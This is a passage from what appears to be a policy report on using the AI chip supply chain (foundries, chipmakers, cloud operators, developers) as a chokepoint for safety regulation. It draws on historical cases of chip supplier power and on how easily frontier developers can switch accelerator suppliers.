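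The shortage also reduces the cost of enforcing a rule. If TSMC refuses an order from a start-up, it loses little, because another customer will take the capacity at a similar price. Refusing Nvidia, its largest customer, would cost TSMC much more, because nobody else could quickly replace orders of that size.

The United States already makes foundries check their customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires them to presume that certain advanced processors are restricted AI chips unless an exception applies. The main exceptions depend on whether the Bureau has approved the company that designed the chip or the company that packages it. Some other designers headquartered in Taiwan or certain allied countries qualify if they give the foundry information to pass on to the Bureau.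 The November 2026 rule removed some exceptions for designers from countries that face a licence requirement.

The Bureau wrote the 2025 rule because a foundry may know little about the chips it makes. A contract can forbid the foundry from analysing the customer's design files, and even with the files it may struggle to tell how powerful the finished product will be. But it always knows which manufacturing process it used, and it can confirm the number of transistors with the packaging company.

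A customer could also deceive a foundry by having its chips packaged elsewhere. Under earlier guidance, foundries were supposed to be suspicious of a product with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors. A customer could order processors with 40 billion transistors each, then have another company join two of them in one package, for a total of 80 billion, as many as an H100. As Amkor, SPIL and others take on more packaging, foundries will probably see the finished product less often.

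Some safety duties would suit a foundry despite these limits. It could easily report how many processors it made and for whom, so that a chip register could compare the total with chipmakers' sales. It could also refuse to make accelerators that lack required security features, such as better-protected keys for location checks. Because the foundry may be unable to judge a design itself, an independent inspector would have to certify the design first.

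Foundries are much less suitable for enforcing rules on how developers train models. Nvidia sells its accelerators to many customers, and TSMC does not know which developer will end up with which processor. If TSMC refused to make chips, developers would not feel the effect for months, because processors still have to go through packaging and assembly after fabrication. The refusal would also not affect chips that developers already have.

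Custom chips would partly solve this problem. TSMC can reasonably infer who will use a chip that Broadcom designed for OpenAI, and stopping production would mainly affect OpenAI. As developers order more of their own chips, a regulator can achieve less through Nvidia but can target individual developers more precisely through a foundry. OpenAI could still rent other companies' accelerators, so the rule would have to cover those as well.

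### American law and foreign factories

Most of this capacity is outside the United States. TSMC does most of its manufacturing in Taiwan, SK hynix and Samsung are South Korean, and ASML is Dutch. American law still applies to many of their products through the foreign direct product rule. The rule covers a foreign-made chip if the chip, the factory that made it, or the factory's major equipment is the direct product of certain American technology or software. The Bureau of Industry and Security says that advanced chip production requires American tools, so the rule covers nearly every leading-edge chip. Since December 2024, export controls have also covered some high-bandwidth memory.

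The worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule lets Washington impose legal obligations on TSMC without waiting for Taiwan to pass a law. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule kept that reach for advanced computing even as it abolished most of the AI Diffusion Rule. The November rule also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter controls on the chips they can buy.

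However, export law governs where goods go and who receives them abroad. The government can already use TSMC to keep chips from a Chinese developer, but it would probably need new legislation to make TSMC withhold them from an American one. Congress could, for example, allow accelerators to be imported only if the foundry that made them follows a safety rule. The main federal proposals concentrate on developers and include no such law.

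There is also a limit to what other governments will accept. The Trump administration abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule amid protests from allies and industry. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would have more reason to support a safety rule if they had helped write it and it also bound American developers. Without these governments' support, their companies would have a stronger incentive to replace American tools, although that would take many years. The Bureau also concedes that its existing controls, including the foreign direct product rule, have not entirely stopped restricted chips from reaching China.

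### Comparing the four layers

The table gives each layer rough scores on the three tests of a durable chokepoint. The scores do not measure how much a firm knows about a model's safety. Foundries and memory makers score highest but know the least about it, while developers know the most and score in the middle.

| Layer | Few firms | Hard to go around | Likely to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developers | Medium: five large American developers, but also several strong Chinese ones | Medium: changing chips does not help a developer, but users can turn to foreign open-weight models | Medium: the leaders change slowly, but mainly because training is expensive |
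| Chipmakers | High: Nvidia's chips provide just over 60% of AI compute, and Google's and Amazon's most of the rest | Medium: the largest buyers can order custom chips, but Nvidia has reserved much of the supply chain | Low: custom chips are growing fast, and each new design may add a supplier to cover |
| Cloud operators | Medium: five companies own about 71% of AI compute, and many smaller ones share the rest | Low: a rich developer can build its own data centres, as xAI did | Low: smaller operators account for nearly half of the demand for new construction |
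| Foundries and memory makers | High: TSMC has about 90% of the most advanced fabrication, and three firms make nearly all high-bandwidth memory | High: custom chips need the same suppliers, and new factories take years to build | High for foundries, because Samsung still struggles to win TSMC's customers; medium for memory, because CXMT is growing quickly |

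## How long chip suppliers have kept power over large customers

The low durability score for chipmakers is based on the assumption that large customers will eventually replace them. History only partly supports this assumption. Apple has changed the main processor in its computers twice since 2005, and Microsoft changed both of its main chip suppliers between its first game console and its second. IBM, however, chose Intel's processor design for its personal computers and was still using it 24 years later, when it left that business.

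### IBM, Intel and AMD

IBM launched its personal computer in August 1981 with Intel's 8088 processor. The Computer History Museum's *Intel 386 Microprocessor sole source decision oral history panel* (2008) explains that chip buyers at the time routinely demanded a second source, meaning another company that made the same chip, because factories often had trouble with quality and supply. By most accounts, IBM insisted on one for the PC. Dave House, who ran Intel's microprocessor business, had come from the computer industry and found the custom baffling. In the museum's *Intel 386 Microprocessor Marketing Oral History Panel* (2008), he recalls wondering why a company would spend about 15% of its revenue on research, win the market, and then "give it to our competitor".

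Intel approached AMD about a partnership, according to the Supreme Court of California's *Advanced Micro Devices, Inc. v. Intel Corp* (1994). AMD would have to abandon a partnership with another chipmaker, Zilog, so it wanted assurance that Intel would not cut it off from later generations of chips. The contract they signed in February 1982 ran for ten years but gave AMD no firm right to any future chip. Each company could earn the right to make the other's products by offering products of its own, which a formula valued by size and complexity, but the other company could refuse them.

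IBM also invested in Intel when Intel was short of money. At the end of 1982, IBM paid $250 million for 12% of the company, according to Tech Monitor. It later raised its stake to 20%, at a total cost of $642.7 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *IBM Sells $300 Million of Intel Shares, Ending Stake in Supplier*, though Tech Monitor puts the peak at about 24%. On paper, IBM was unusually well protected against its supplier. Its shares came with a right to a seat on Intel's board, and it had a licence to manufacture Intel's next two PC processors, the 286 and the 386.

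In mid-1984 Intel decided not to give AMD the rights to make the 386 chip. The arbitrator who later heard the dispute found that Intel had resolved to accept no more of AMD's products, so that AMD could never earn those rights. Intel kept this secret, partly because it feared that customers would buy less if they knew the chip would have no second supplier. AMD continued to believe for about two years that the contract would go on.

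When Intel launched the 386 in October 1985, six other companies were already selling 32-bit processors, so a customer that cared only about hardware had plenty of alternatives. But the 386 ran existing PC programs unchanged, which the Intel managers on the museum's panel describe as one of its main advantages. Many customers had also written their own software in a low-level language tied to Intel's design, which made switching to another chip expensive. Intel had learned how strictly customers required compatibility from an earlier chip, the 186, which ran only some PC programs and failed in the markets that needed all of them. Instead of relying on a second supplier, Intel made the 386 in several of its own factories, so that a fire or an earthquake at one would not stop supply.

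IBM was in no hurry to use Intel's new 386 chip. It replaced its PCs about every three years, it wanted to benefit for longer from its second-source arrangement for the 286, and some of its executives disliked having a $6,000 PC that could do the work of IBM's own $15,000 workstation. Intel did not have to wait for IBM, its largest customer, because other companies could build machines that ran the same programs. It turned to Compaq, a young company that wanted to establish itself, which brought out a 386 machine first. IBM followed in 1987.

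IBM's shares in Intel did not help it. In early 1986 it gave up its right to a seat on Intel's board, citing technical reasons connected with a debt offering, according to the Los Angeles Times' *IBM is waiving its right to a seat on Intel’s board* (1986). In June 1987 it sold 8.9 million shares back to Intel for $361.6 million, and later that year it sold the rest of its direct holding for just over $300 million. IBM then accounted for only about 10% of Intel's sales. It had sold most of its claim on Intel's profits just as they began to recover. Intel earned $248 million in 1987 after losing $173 million the year before, and one of its marketing managers recalls that the 386 brought in about half of its revenue by 1989.

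AMD asked a court to order arbitration in April 1987. The case lasted four and a half years and took 355 days of hearings. Electronic Design's *A Conversation With Judge J. Barton Phelps* puts AMD's claim at $2.3 billion. The arbitrator found that Intel had acted in bad faith, but also that AMD should have started copying the 386 as soon as the chip became available in July 1986. AMD started later and had no version of its own until March 1991. The award for Intel's bad faith was $1 and a free, permanent licence to any Intel technology in AMD's chip. The Supreme Court of California upheld the licence in December 1994, nearly eight years after AMD first went to court. By then Intel had released two further generations of processor.

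IBM joined Apple and Motorola in 1991 to develop a competing design, PowerPC, but it never displaced Intel's in ordinary PCs. IBM sold its PC business to Lenovo in 2005. AMD became a lasting competitor that designed its own processors for the same software, so PC makers eventually got a second source, although it was different from the one they had been promised.

### Microsoft and Nvidia

In March 2000 Nvidia agreed to develop two chips for Microsoft's first game console, the Xbox, and Microsoft paid it $200 million in advance the next month. The advance was more than half of Nvidia's revenue for the previous financial year, which its *Form 10-K* (2002) gives as $374.5 million. After the Xbox went on sale in November 2001, each company depended heavily on the other. Microsoft could not put a different graphics chip in a console that already had games written for it, and Nvidia had no other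 customer for chips designed around the Xbox.

In April 2002, at about the time its purchases used up the advance, Microsoft asked an arbitration panel to cut the price, award damages and make Nvidia supply as many chips as Microsoft ordered. Nvidia denied having promised to fill every order. Microsoft urgently wanted cheaper chips because it was about to cut the price of the console, which fell from $299 to $199 the following month. The panel first issued an interim ruling that Nvidia must meet Microsoft's "reasonable requirements", without setting a minimum or maximum, according to GameSpot's *Nvidia ordered to supply Xbox chips*.

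The companies settled in February 2003. Nvidia's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2003) does not give the new price, but it records $40.4 million of extra revenue from the settlement, equal to 27% of Nvidia's pre-tax profit that year. During the dispute, Nvidia had been setting aside the difference between what Microsoft paid and what Microsoft said it owed, so Nvidia probably kept at least part of the disputed money. Nvidia also agreed to work with Microsoft on making the chips cheaper.

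Nvidia then lost the next console. Microsoft (2003) announced in August, six months after the settlement, that Nvidia's main competitor, ATI, would develop the graphics for future Xbox products. In November Microsoft licensed processor technology from IBM, replacing Intel, which had supplied the first Xbox's main processor. Licensing a design instead of buying finished chips can let a console maker arrange the manufacturing itself and keep the savings as production gets cheaper. The Xbox 360 went on sale in November 2005.

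Nvidia appears to have defended a fairly small sum and lost a large customer, since Microsoft accounted for 23% of Nvidia's revenue, or about $440 million, in the year of the settlement. But Nvidia may not have wanted Microsoft's next order at the price Microsoft was willing to pay, because the Xbox chips had lower profit margins than Nvidia's PC products and, by the end of 2004, Nvidia had an agreement to develop the graphics for Sony's PlayStation 3.

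A console maker can change suppliers far more easily than a PC maker can, because buyers expect a new console to need new games. The Xbox 360 sold well even though it ran only some original Xbox games, by emulating the older console's hardware.

### Apple's computer processors

Apple began selling computers with PowerPC processors in 1994, after moving its software from an older Motorola design. Both IBM and Motorola made PowerPC chips, so Apple seemed to have a second source. But by 2003 the two suppliers were making different chips for different machines. Motorola's were falling behind, and IBM's fastest ran too hot for a laptop. In June 2003 Steve Jobs, Apple's chief executive, promised a 3-gigahertz version of IBM's chip within a year, but it never arrived. Apple was a modest customer for IBM, which was also about to supply processors for Microsoft, Sony and Nintendo game consoles.

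So the quarrel was mainly about performance and attention, and only partly about price. In June 2005 Jobs announced that Apple would move to Intel. Apple had secretly kept a version of its operating system running on Intel processors for five years in case it needed to switch. It began selling Intel-based Macs in January 2006 and had converted the whole range by August. A program called Rosetta translated old software as it ran, so customers did not have to replace everything at once.

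Intel also had a chance to supply the iPhone's processor. Paul Otellini, Intel's chief executive at the time, later said that Intel turned it down because Apple's price was below Intel's forecast cost, and that the forecast was wrong. Apple used processors based on designs from Arm instead. In 2008 Apple bought P.A. Semi, a small chip design company, for $278 million, and in 2010 it put its own processor in the iPad. Phones then gave Apple a reason to design a better processor every year and enough sales to pay for it.

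In June 2020 Apple announced that it would replace the Intel processors in its computers with its own. The first Macs with Apple's M1 chip went on sale that November, and Apple stopped selling its last Intel model in June 2023. Intel lost a prominent customer but kept most of the PC market. Other PC makers did not own Windows or the programs their customers used, so none of them could do what Apple had done.

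### Apple's phone chips

Qualcomm sells modems, the chips that connect a phone to a mobile network, and owns many of the patents that any modern phone needs. From 2011 to 2016 it supplied the modem in every new iPhone, and paid Apple large sums on the condition that Apple didn't buy from anyone else. Apple then brought in a second supplier, Intel, whose modem appeared in some versions of the iPhone 7 in September 2016.

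Apple sued Qualcomm in January 2017, claiming that Qualcomm owed it nearly $1 billion and charged too much for its patents. Apple's contract manufacturers stopped paying royalties to Qualcomm. Apple's chief operating officer later testified that Qualcomm had refused to sell it modems for the 2018 iPhones, so Apple bought them all from Intel. But Intel was late with a 5G modem, and without one Apple risked falling behind every other maker of expensive phones.

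Apple settled with Qualcomm on 16 April 2019, as the trial was starting. It made a one-off payment, took a six-year patent licence with an option for two more years, and agreed to buy modems for several years. Qualcomm recorded about $4.7 billion of revenue from the settlement. Within hours, Intel announced it was leaving the 5G phone modem business. It had no other large customer for its phone modems, so its investment was worth little without Apple. Intel sold most of the business to Apple for $1 billion and later told a court that it had lost several billion dollars on the sale.

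The deal brought Apple about 2,200 employees and a large stock of patents. Even so, Apple's first modem, the C1, did not reach customers until February 2025, in the iPhone 16e. The main iPhone 17 models released that September still used Qualcomm modems. Apple also has to pay for Qualcomm's patents no matter who makes the modem.

Imagination Technologies, a British company, had much less power over Apple. It had licensed the design of the iPhone's graphics processor to Apple since 2007, and Apple provided about half of its revenue and owned about 8% of its shares. In April 2017 Imagination disclosed that Apple would stop using its technology in new products within 15 months to two years. Its share price fell by more than 60% in a day. That September, Apple released an iPhone with a graphics processor of its own design, and Imagination agreed to sell itself to an investment fund for £550 million.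 Imagination doubted that Apple could have designed a graphics processor without using Imagination's intellectual property, and in 2020 the two companies signed a new licence.

Apple replaced Imagination's graphics processor within months of telling the company, but took more than five years to replace the modem. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because Apple must have started on its graphics processor long before it told Imagination. Still, the modem was harder to replace. The graphics processor only had to work with Apple's own software, through interfaces that Apple controlled, while a modem has to work with old and new equipment on hundreds of mobile networks around the world, none of which Apple controlled.

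### ASML and its three largest customers

By 2012 ASML needed to finish two very expensive projects, EUV lithography and machines for larger, 450-millimetre silicon wafers. Only a few companies would buy either kind of machine. If ASML paid for all the development, those companies could wait, or demand a low price once ASML had spent the money. The customers, for their part, worried that the machines would arrive late or not at all.

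ASML therefore asked its customers to share the cost. In July and August 2012, Intel, TSMC and Samsung promised about €1.4 billion for research over five years. They also bought 23% of ASML for about €3.9 billion, with Intel taking 15%, TSMC 5% and Samsung 3%. ASML passed the money from the sale to its other shareholders. The shares carried no ordinary voting rights, but they gave the three customers part of any profit ASML made by charging them more. Customers that had paid nothing could also buy the resulting machines.

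The industry soon shelved the larger wafers. EUV took longer than the companies had hoped and did not reach large-scale production until about 2019. Intel had paid the most, but TSMC and Samsung used EUV years before it did. TSMC sold its ASML shares in 2015. None of the three has found another supplier of EUV machines, and the programme helped make ASML impossible to replace.

### The durations compared

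The third column of the table starts from the first public evidence that a company had decided to leave. Some companies had begun preparing years earlier.

| Customer and supplier | Years of dependence | From decision to first replacement product | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM and Intel (PC processors) | 24 (1981 to 2005) | IBM never left; AMD's 386 arrived almost seven years after Intel decided to exclude it | Intel and Compaq, and later AMD |
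| Microsoft and Nvidia (Xbox graphics) | 4 (2001 to 2005) | 2 years 3 months | Nvidia in the settlement, probably; Microsoft and ATI in the next console |
| Apple and IBM/Motorola (Mac processors) | 12 (1994 to 2006) | 7 months | Apple and Intel |
| Apple and Intel (Mac processors) | 14 (2006 to 2020) | 5 months | Apple, and TSMC as its manufacturer |
| Apple and Qualcomm (phone modems) | At least 14 (from 2011), except for the new models of 2018 and 2019 | 5 years 7 months, from the purchase of Intel's modem business | Qualcomm in 2019; Apple from 2025 |
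| Apple and Imagination (phone graphics) | 10 (2007 to 2017) | 5 months | Apple |
| Intel, TSMC and Samsung, and ASML (EUV machines) | 14 so far (from 2012) | No replacement exists | ASML, and TSMC among its customers |

Every supplier in the table kept its customer for at least ten years, except Nvidia, which supplied the Xbox for four. Ten years would be long enough to base a law on a supplier's power, but that power could end with very little warning. In three of Apple's four changes, the public learned of the decision five to seven months before the new product appeared. A regulator that relied on such announcements would have had no time to write a new rule. Purchases of design companies and large-scale hiring of chip engineers would have been better warnings, since Apple bought P.A. Semi more than twelve years before the M1.

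Who manufactures the replacement chips also matters for regulation. Intel manufactured the processors it designed for Macs, but TSMC makes the M1 and C1, which Apple designed itself. Regulators with a rule on chip designers would have had to extend it each time Apple switched designers, while a rule on TSMC would have covered Apple's new chips from the start.

### Which remedies worked

A second source helped customers only under fairly strict conditions. Under its contract with Intel, AMD was a second source for the first PC processors and the 286, but not for the 386, the generation that mattered most. Apple's two PowerPC suppliers did not make interchangeable chips, so neither could make up for the other's delays. For about two years, Intel's modem let Apple credibly threaten to switch from Qualcomm, until Intel fell behind on 5G. Apple's outside option then weakened, and the terms moved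 in Qualcomm's favour. Both theories of bargaining would predict this if the lost option had been good enough to matter.

Contracts worked better for chips already in production than for future ones. Microsoft's agreement let an arbitrator keep the supply going while the companies argued about the price, and they settled in less than ten months. AMD's contract left every future product open to negotiation, and the 386 was obsolete by the time the courts had finished. A developer that signs a long contract for accelerators is in Microsoft's position for the chips the contract specifies, but closer to AMD's for later ones.

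Minority stakes did little for either customers or suppliers. In the earlier example of hold-up, a customer that owned 20% of its supplier, as IBM did, would recover only 3 of the 15 it overpaid, and IBM sold its shares before it could collect much. Apple left Imagination despite owning a stake in it. ASML's programme was more successful, mainly because customers paid for research before they knew whether it would succeed. Their funding made possible an investment too risky for one company, but it gave them no alternative to ASML.

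The hope of future orders restrained suppliers less than one might expect. Nvidia could have lowered its price to improve its chances of supplying Microsoft's next console. But a new console comes out only every four or five years, and Microsoft could still have chosen another supplier. Qualcomm had even less reason to offer Apple better terms once it knew that Apple was looking for a way to stop buying from it.

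Designing its own chips gave Apple the most lasting protection. The strategy took years of preparation, very large sales, and a foundry willing to make the chips. It also required control of the software, which IBM lacked. Microsoft owned the PC's operating system and was free to sell it to Compaq, and thousands of other companies owned the programs.

### Where the comparison misleads

The table probably makes chip suppliers look easier to replace than they usually are. All five cases are famous, most of them because something went wrong, while a customer that buys from the same supplier for thirty years without a quarrel leaves few court records and gets little press coverage. The PC makers that stayed with Intel through the 1990s and 2000s greatly outnumber the companies in the table that left a supplier. Apple also accounts for four of the seven rows, and it is unusual in having enormous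 sales and control over nearly everything that runs on its devices.

How long a supplier's power lasts can also be measured only roughly. Intel's power over the PC market outlasted its power over any one customer by decades, and it still limits what most PC makers can do. Qualcomm earns money from its patents even on phones that don't contain its chips. A supplier's bargaining power weakens once a customer can credibly threaten to leave, which may be long before the customer leaves, if it ever does.

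The customers in these disputes wanted lower prices, faster chips or more attention from the supplier, which any good alternative supplier would have given them. None of the disputes involved a safety rule. A developer trying to escape one would need a supplier that the rule did not cover. The cases are therefore good evidence of how long a regulator could rely on a particular chipmaker, but not of whether developers could avoid a rule that applied to every chipmaker.

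### Intel in PCs or Apple's suppliers

An accelerator supplier would be in a position like Intel's in PCs if most buyers ran software they didn't write and could not easily convert. There would also need to be many medium-sized buyers, none of which could afford to develop its own chip, so that the supplier could favour one of them, as Intel did with Compaq, whenever a large customer held back. Some of this is already true, since many smaller cloud operators rent chips to customers who bring their own software and expect it to work.

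The market for AI chips would resemble the market for Apple's chips if a few buyers made most of the purchases, controlled their own software, and could get enough foundry capacity. The largest companies fit this description quite well. Nvidia already depends on a few large customers, and a frontier developer writes much of the software that runs its models. How quickly such a developer could leave Nvidia depends on whether an accelerator is more like Apple's graphics processor, which had to meet only Apple's requirements, or like a modem, which had to work with much equipment that Apple did not control.

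Both patterns could hold at once, as they did in PCs when Apple left Intel and nearly all other PC makers stayed. Nvidia would then keep thousands of smaller customers for many years while the largest developers moved to their own chips. A safety rule that worked only through Nvidia would cover those smaller customers but miss the companies that train the most capable models.

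## Whether model developers can change chip supplier

Anthropic trains and runs its Claude models on accelerators from three companies, while xAI appears to rely entirely on Nvidia. OpenAI and Meta fall somewhere in between, and Google DeepMind uses its parent company's chips. Most of these developers would depend less on Nvidia if every announced deal went ahead. But many of the deals are for chips that nobody has made yet, so developers can use these orders in negotiations but cannot yet train models on the chips.

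### Chips in service and chips on order

Anthropic has the most varied chip supply. In April 2026 it wrote that it trains and runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) adds AMD's GPUs, based on the prospectus Anthropic filed in October. According to Peake's *AI Chip Architectures*, Claude runs on more than a million Trainium chips. Epoch AI estimates that the site Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had reached 300,000 H100-equivalents by June 2025. Colossus 1, the Nvidia cluster in Memphis that Anthropic now rents from SpaceX, had reached 200,000 in February 2025.

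Anthropic has ordered far more, with an October 2025 agreement for up to 1 million TPUs, which need over a gigawatt of power, according to Bloomberg's *Google’s TPU Chips Find an AI Sweet Spot Decade After Debut* (2025). inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude* lists about 3.5 gigawatts of further TPU capacity from 2027, and up to 5 gigawatts of Trainium, some of it probably already running. According to Martindale's *Anthropic co-designing custom AI inference chips to bypass costly Nvidia GPUs* (2026), Anthropic is also helping to design a chip for inference (running finished models), which Samsung may manufacture, but the chip is still only planned.

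OpenAI depends more heavily on Nvidia. In 2025 it was using AMD's chips on a limited basis and had ordered 6 gigawatts more, according to *OpenAI's latest multi-billion dollar chip deal would give it six gigawatts*. Peake notes that Cerebras, a start-up that makes unusually large chips, also runs some of OpenAI's models. OpenAI has agreed to use Trainium and plans to install 10 gigawatts of its own chips, designed with Broadcom. Broadcom had begun shipping the first of these, called Jalapeno, by September 2026. OpenAI plans to put it into use by the end of the year, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI reportedly plans to buy Google’s TPU chips alongside Nvidia* (2026).

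The evidence that OpenAI will use TPUs is weaker. Reuters reported in June 2025 that OpenAI had begun renting them, but OpenAI soon said it had no active plans to use them in its products. On 27 October 2026 The Information reported, from a single source, that OpenAI plans to buy TPUs. *OpenAI Plans to Buy Google’s Chips as Part of Its AI Build-Out* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that a source also told Bloomberg about the plan and said the final terms were not yet known. Neither OpenAI nor Google has confirmed the plan.

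Meta trains mainly on Nvidia's chips, has used AMD's to run its models, and has its own chips for recommending posts and advertisements. It has ordered 6 gigawatts of chips from AMD. In February, SiliconANGLE (2026) relayed a report that Meta had made a deal for Google's TPUs and was also discussing buying them for its own data centres.

| Developer | In use for training | In use for running models | Ordered, with most still to come | Reported or planned |
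|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Trainium, TPUs, Nvidia | Trainium, TPUs, Nvidia (Anthropic also uses AMD, for unspecified work) | Up to 5 GW of Trainium; up to 1 million TPUs, then about 3.5 GW more from 2027 | Its own inference chip, perhaps made by Samsung |
| OpenAI | Nvidia | Nvidia, Cerebras, some AMD | 6 GW from AMD; Trainium; 10 GW of its own chips, with first deliveries in 2026 | Purchase of TPUs |
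| Google DeepMind | TPUs | TPUs | More TPUs | |
| Meta | Nvidia | Nvidia, AMD | 6 GW from AMD | TPUs |
| xAI | Nvidia | Nvidia | More Nvidia | |

Some of the new chips can run only inference, not training. Most of Anthropic's compute goes to research and development rather than to serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). An inference chip could therefore replace only part of the compute Anthropic buys, and probably not the part that matters most to a regulator of training runs.

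### What a switch involves

Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, is the usual explanation for why customers stay. Researchers generally describe a model in a framework such as PyTorch or JAX, which can work with several kinds of chip. The framework runs kernels, short programs that each carry out one step, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Frontier developers write many of their most important kernels by hand, because even a small gain in speed saves a lot of money across hundreds of thousands of chips. A kernel written in CUDA will not run on a TPU, so engineers must write a new one. AMD's tools imitate CUDA closely, which reduces the rewriting but not the work of making the code fast.

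Switching to a cheaper chip may save nothing if the model runs more slowly on it. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in November 2025 that Google's seventh-generation TPU cost Google about 44% less to own and run than Nvidia's GB200, which has a slightly higher peak speed. If a model ran 56% as fast on the TPU as on the GB200, Google would save nothing. An outside customer also pays Google's profit margin, so a smaller loss of speed would eliminate its savings.

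The chips are also networked differently. Nvidia connects 72 GPUs in a rack so that any two can exchange data at full speed. Google links up to 9,216 TPUs in a grid where each chip connects directly to only six neighbours. Engineers therefore have to divide a model among the chips differently. The racks, cooling and power supply differ too. If a developer rents from a cloud operator, the operator handles most of the construction, but the developer still has to adapt its software.

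A developer that changes chip supplier also has to keep the new cluster running. Thousands of chips work in step during training, and a single failure can stop them all. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia H100s in 2024, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. The H100 was the most widely used AI chip of its time, so a developer that moves to a less familiar chip will probably have more interruptions at first.

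Using several kinds of chip also creates errors that are hard to find. In September 2025, Anthropic explained that a wrong setting on its TPU servers had caused Claude to put Thai or Chinese characters into some English answers. A separate fault in the TPU's compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, had sometimes made Claude choose unlikely words.

No developer appears to have published how long it took to move a frontier model from one chip family to another, or how fast the model ran afterwards. The nearest evidence comes from Anthropic's prospectus. Forlini reports that Anthropic built software to assign each job to a suitable chip, which took "years of significant investment". OpenAI seems to be much less advanced. According to 龙, in *OpenAI拟采购谷歌TPU芯片，英伟达主导地位遭受挑战*, it recently advertised for an engineer to lead the optimisation of its frontier models for TPUs, which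 suggests that the work is at an early stage. Google says it had its first TPU running applications at full speed in its data centres within 22 days of testing the first working chip, but it had designed both the chip and the applications.

A company that has used only CUDA might therefore need a year or more before it could train a frontier model on another supplier's chips, though this is little better than a guess. Coding models may shorten this time by helping to write new kernels, since engineers can easily check whether a kernel gives the right answer and how fast it runs.

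Anthropic has already paid most of this cost, and can move its next job between suppliers fairly cheaply. In the earlier example of hold-up, the price rose from 50 to 65 once the developer's software ran on only one chip. Under the simpler theory of bargaining, keeping a second version of the software that runs on another chip is therefore worth up to 15 per chip to the developer, even if it never uses that version.

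But a developer whose software runs on TPUs also has to be able to get them. Google's sales to other companies have left even its own researchers waiting for TPUs, according to The Next Web. Anthropic could run its models on Google's or Amazon's chips, but it still agreed in 2026 to rent large numbers of Nvidia GPUs from SpaceX. For Anthropic, the main obstacle to leaving Nvidia now is probably the supply of other chips, and for xAI it is both supply and software.

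### Custom chips as products and as threats

A developer that designs its own chip has to wait longer. Reuters reported in October 2024 that OpenAI was working with Broadcom on a chip. OpenAI expects to start using it at the end of 2026, more than two years later, even though Richard Ho, who leads its chip team, previously worked on TPUs at Google. Google took about 15 months to design its first TPU and put it into service in 2015, but that chip only ran trained models and was far simpler than a modern accelerator. Google did not say it would sell TPUs for use in customers' own data centres until April 2026.

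Some observers think these projects are partly meant to win discounts from Nvidia. SiliconANGLE says Meta could get better prices by playing chipmakers off against one another. 龙 reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acted quickly in 2025 after news that OpenAI was using TPUs, and that the two companies then reached a new agreement. SemiAnalysis estimated that OpenAI had saved about 30% on its Nvidia chips before deploying any TPUs. The saving is hard to verify because the negotiations were private and OpenAI's agreements with Nvidia include investment and credit as well as prices.

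A small discount on the chips a developer already buys could pay for a project to design its own. Reuters reported in February 2025 that designing one version of such a chip could cost $500 million, and that the software and other parts could double the bill. If a developer spends $40 billion a year on Nvidia's accelerators, a 2.5% discount for one year would cover the full $1 billion, even if the developer then cancelled the project.

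Huang has asked why a customer would develop a custom chip that is no better than one it can buy. In the simpler theory of bargaining, even an inferior alternative lowers the supplier's price, so a mediocre chip can save the developer enough to cover its cost if the supplier believes the developer would use it.

Chip projects may also help attract investors. Anthropic described its multi-chip software in a prospectus, a document written to sell shares, and independence from suppliers appeals to investors. But investors can sue a company for misleading them, so the software very likely exists, even if Anthropic presents it in the best light.

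A model developer's chip project adds a chip that the rules have to cover only if it reaches volume production. If it only wins discounts, the regulator is left with the same suppliers as before. Outsiders cannot tell which kind of project they are looking at until deliveries begin. Broadcom's shipments to OpenAI make it unlikely that Jalapeno is only a way to bargain for lower prices, but they do not show that OpenAI will install close to 10 gigawatts.

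### Why Nvidia's margin has stayed high

Nvidia's profits have not suffered so far, even if its large customers have better alternatives. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, rose from 57% in the financial year that ended in January 2023 to 73% the year after. It was 75% in the quarter that ended in October 2026. Data-centre revenue reached $89 billion in the previous quarter, more than twice as much as a year earlier, according to *OpenAI Is Buying Google's AI Chips* (Ehsan, 2026).

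The shortage of accelerators explains much of this. Other suppliers have few chips to spare, so the developer's position improves very little, while the chipmaker's improves greatly because another customer will take anything the developer refuses. In the worked example, suppose better TPUs raise the developer's outside option from 30 to 40, while the shortage raises the chipmaker's from 10 to 20. The price stays at 50, or at 60 under the newer theory of bargaining. The price can therefore hold steady even when the developer's alternatives have improved, and the improvement may lower it only when the shortage ends.

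The market is also growing so fast that a chipmaker can lose share and still sell more computing power. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If Nvidia's share of those sales fell from 60% to 45% in a year, it would still sell nearly twice as much computing power as before.

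An average margin can also hide different prices for different customers. Thousands of smaller companies use software written for CUDA and cannot afford to rewrite it, so Nvidia could keep charging them a high price while giving OpenAI or Meta a discount. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts which chips researchers mention in their papers, and finds that start-ups' chips appear very rarely compared with Nvidia's and are not ending CUDA's dominance. This is better evidence about universities and small laboratories than about frontier developers, but those smaller customers are the ones Nvidia is most likely to keep.

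There is also some evidence that Nvidia's position is getting stronger. *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition* (Chen, 2026) describes Nvidia's dominance as spreading from training further into inference. Inference should be easier for rivals to enter than training, because a finished model can run on far fewer chips and a failure interrupts much less work. If Nvidia is gaining there, the cost of rewriting software may matter less than the quality and availability of Nvidia's chips.

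Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia supplied just over 60% of the world's AI compute in January 2026, counting all the chips in Epoch AI's records, old and new. Epoch AI's data start in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the other chipmakers, so it cannot give a fully comparable share for earlier years. Nvidia's share could change quickly. If the world's total compute tripled in a year and Nvidia supplied 45% of the added compute, its share of the total would fall from 60% to 50%.

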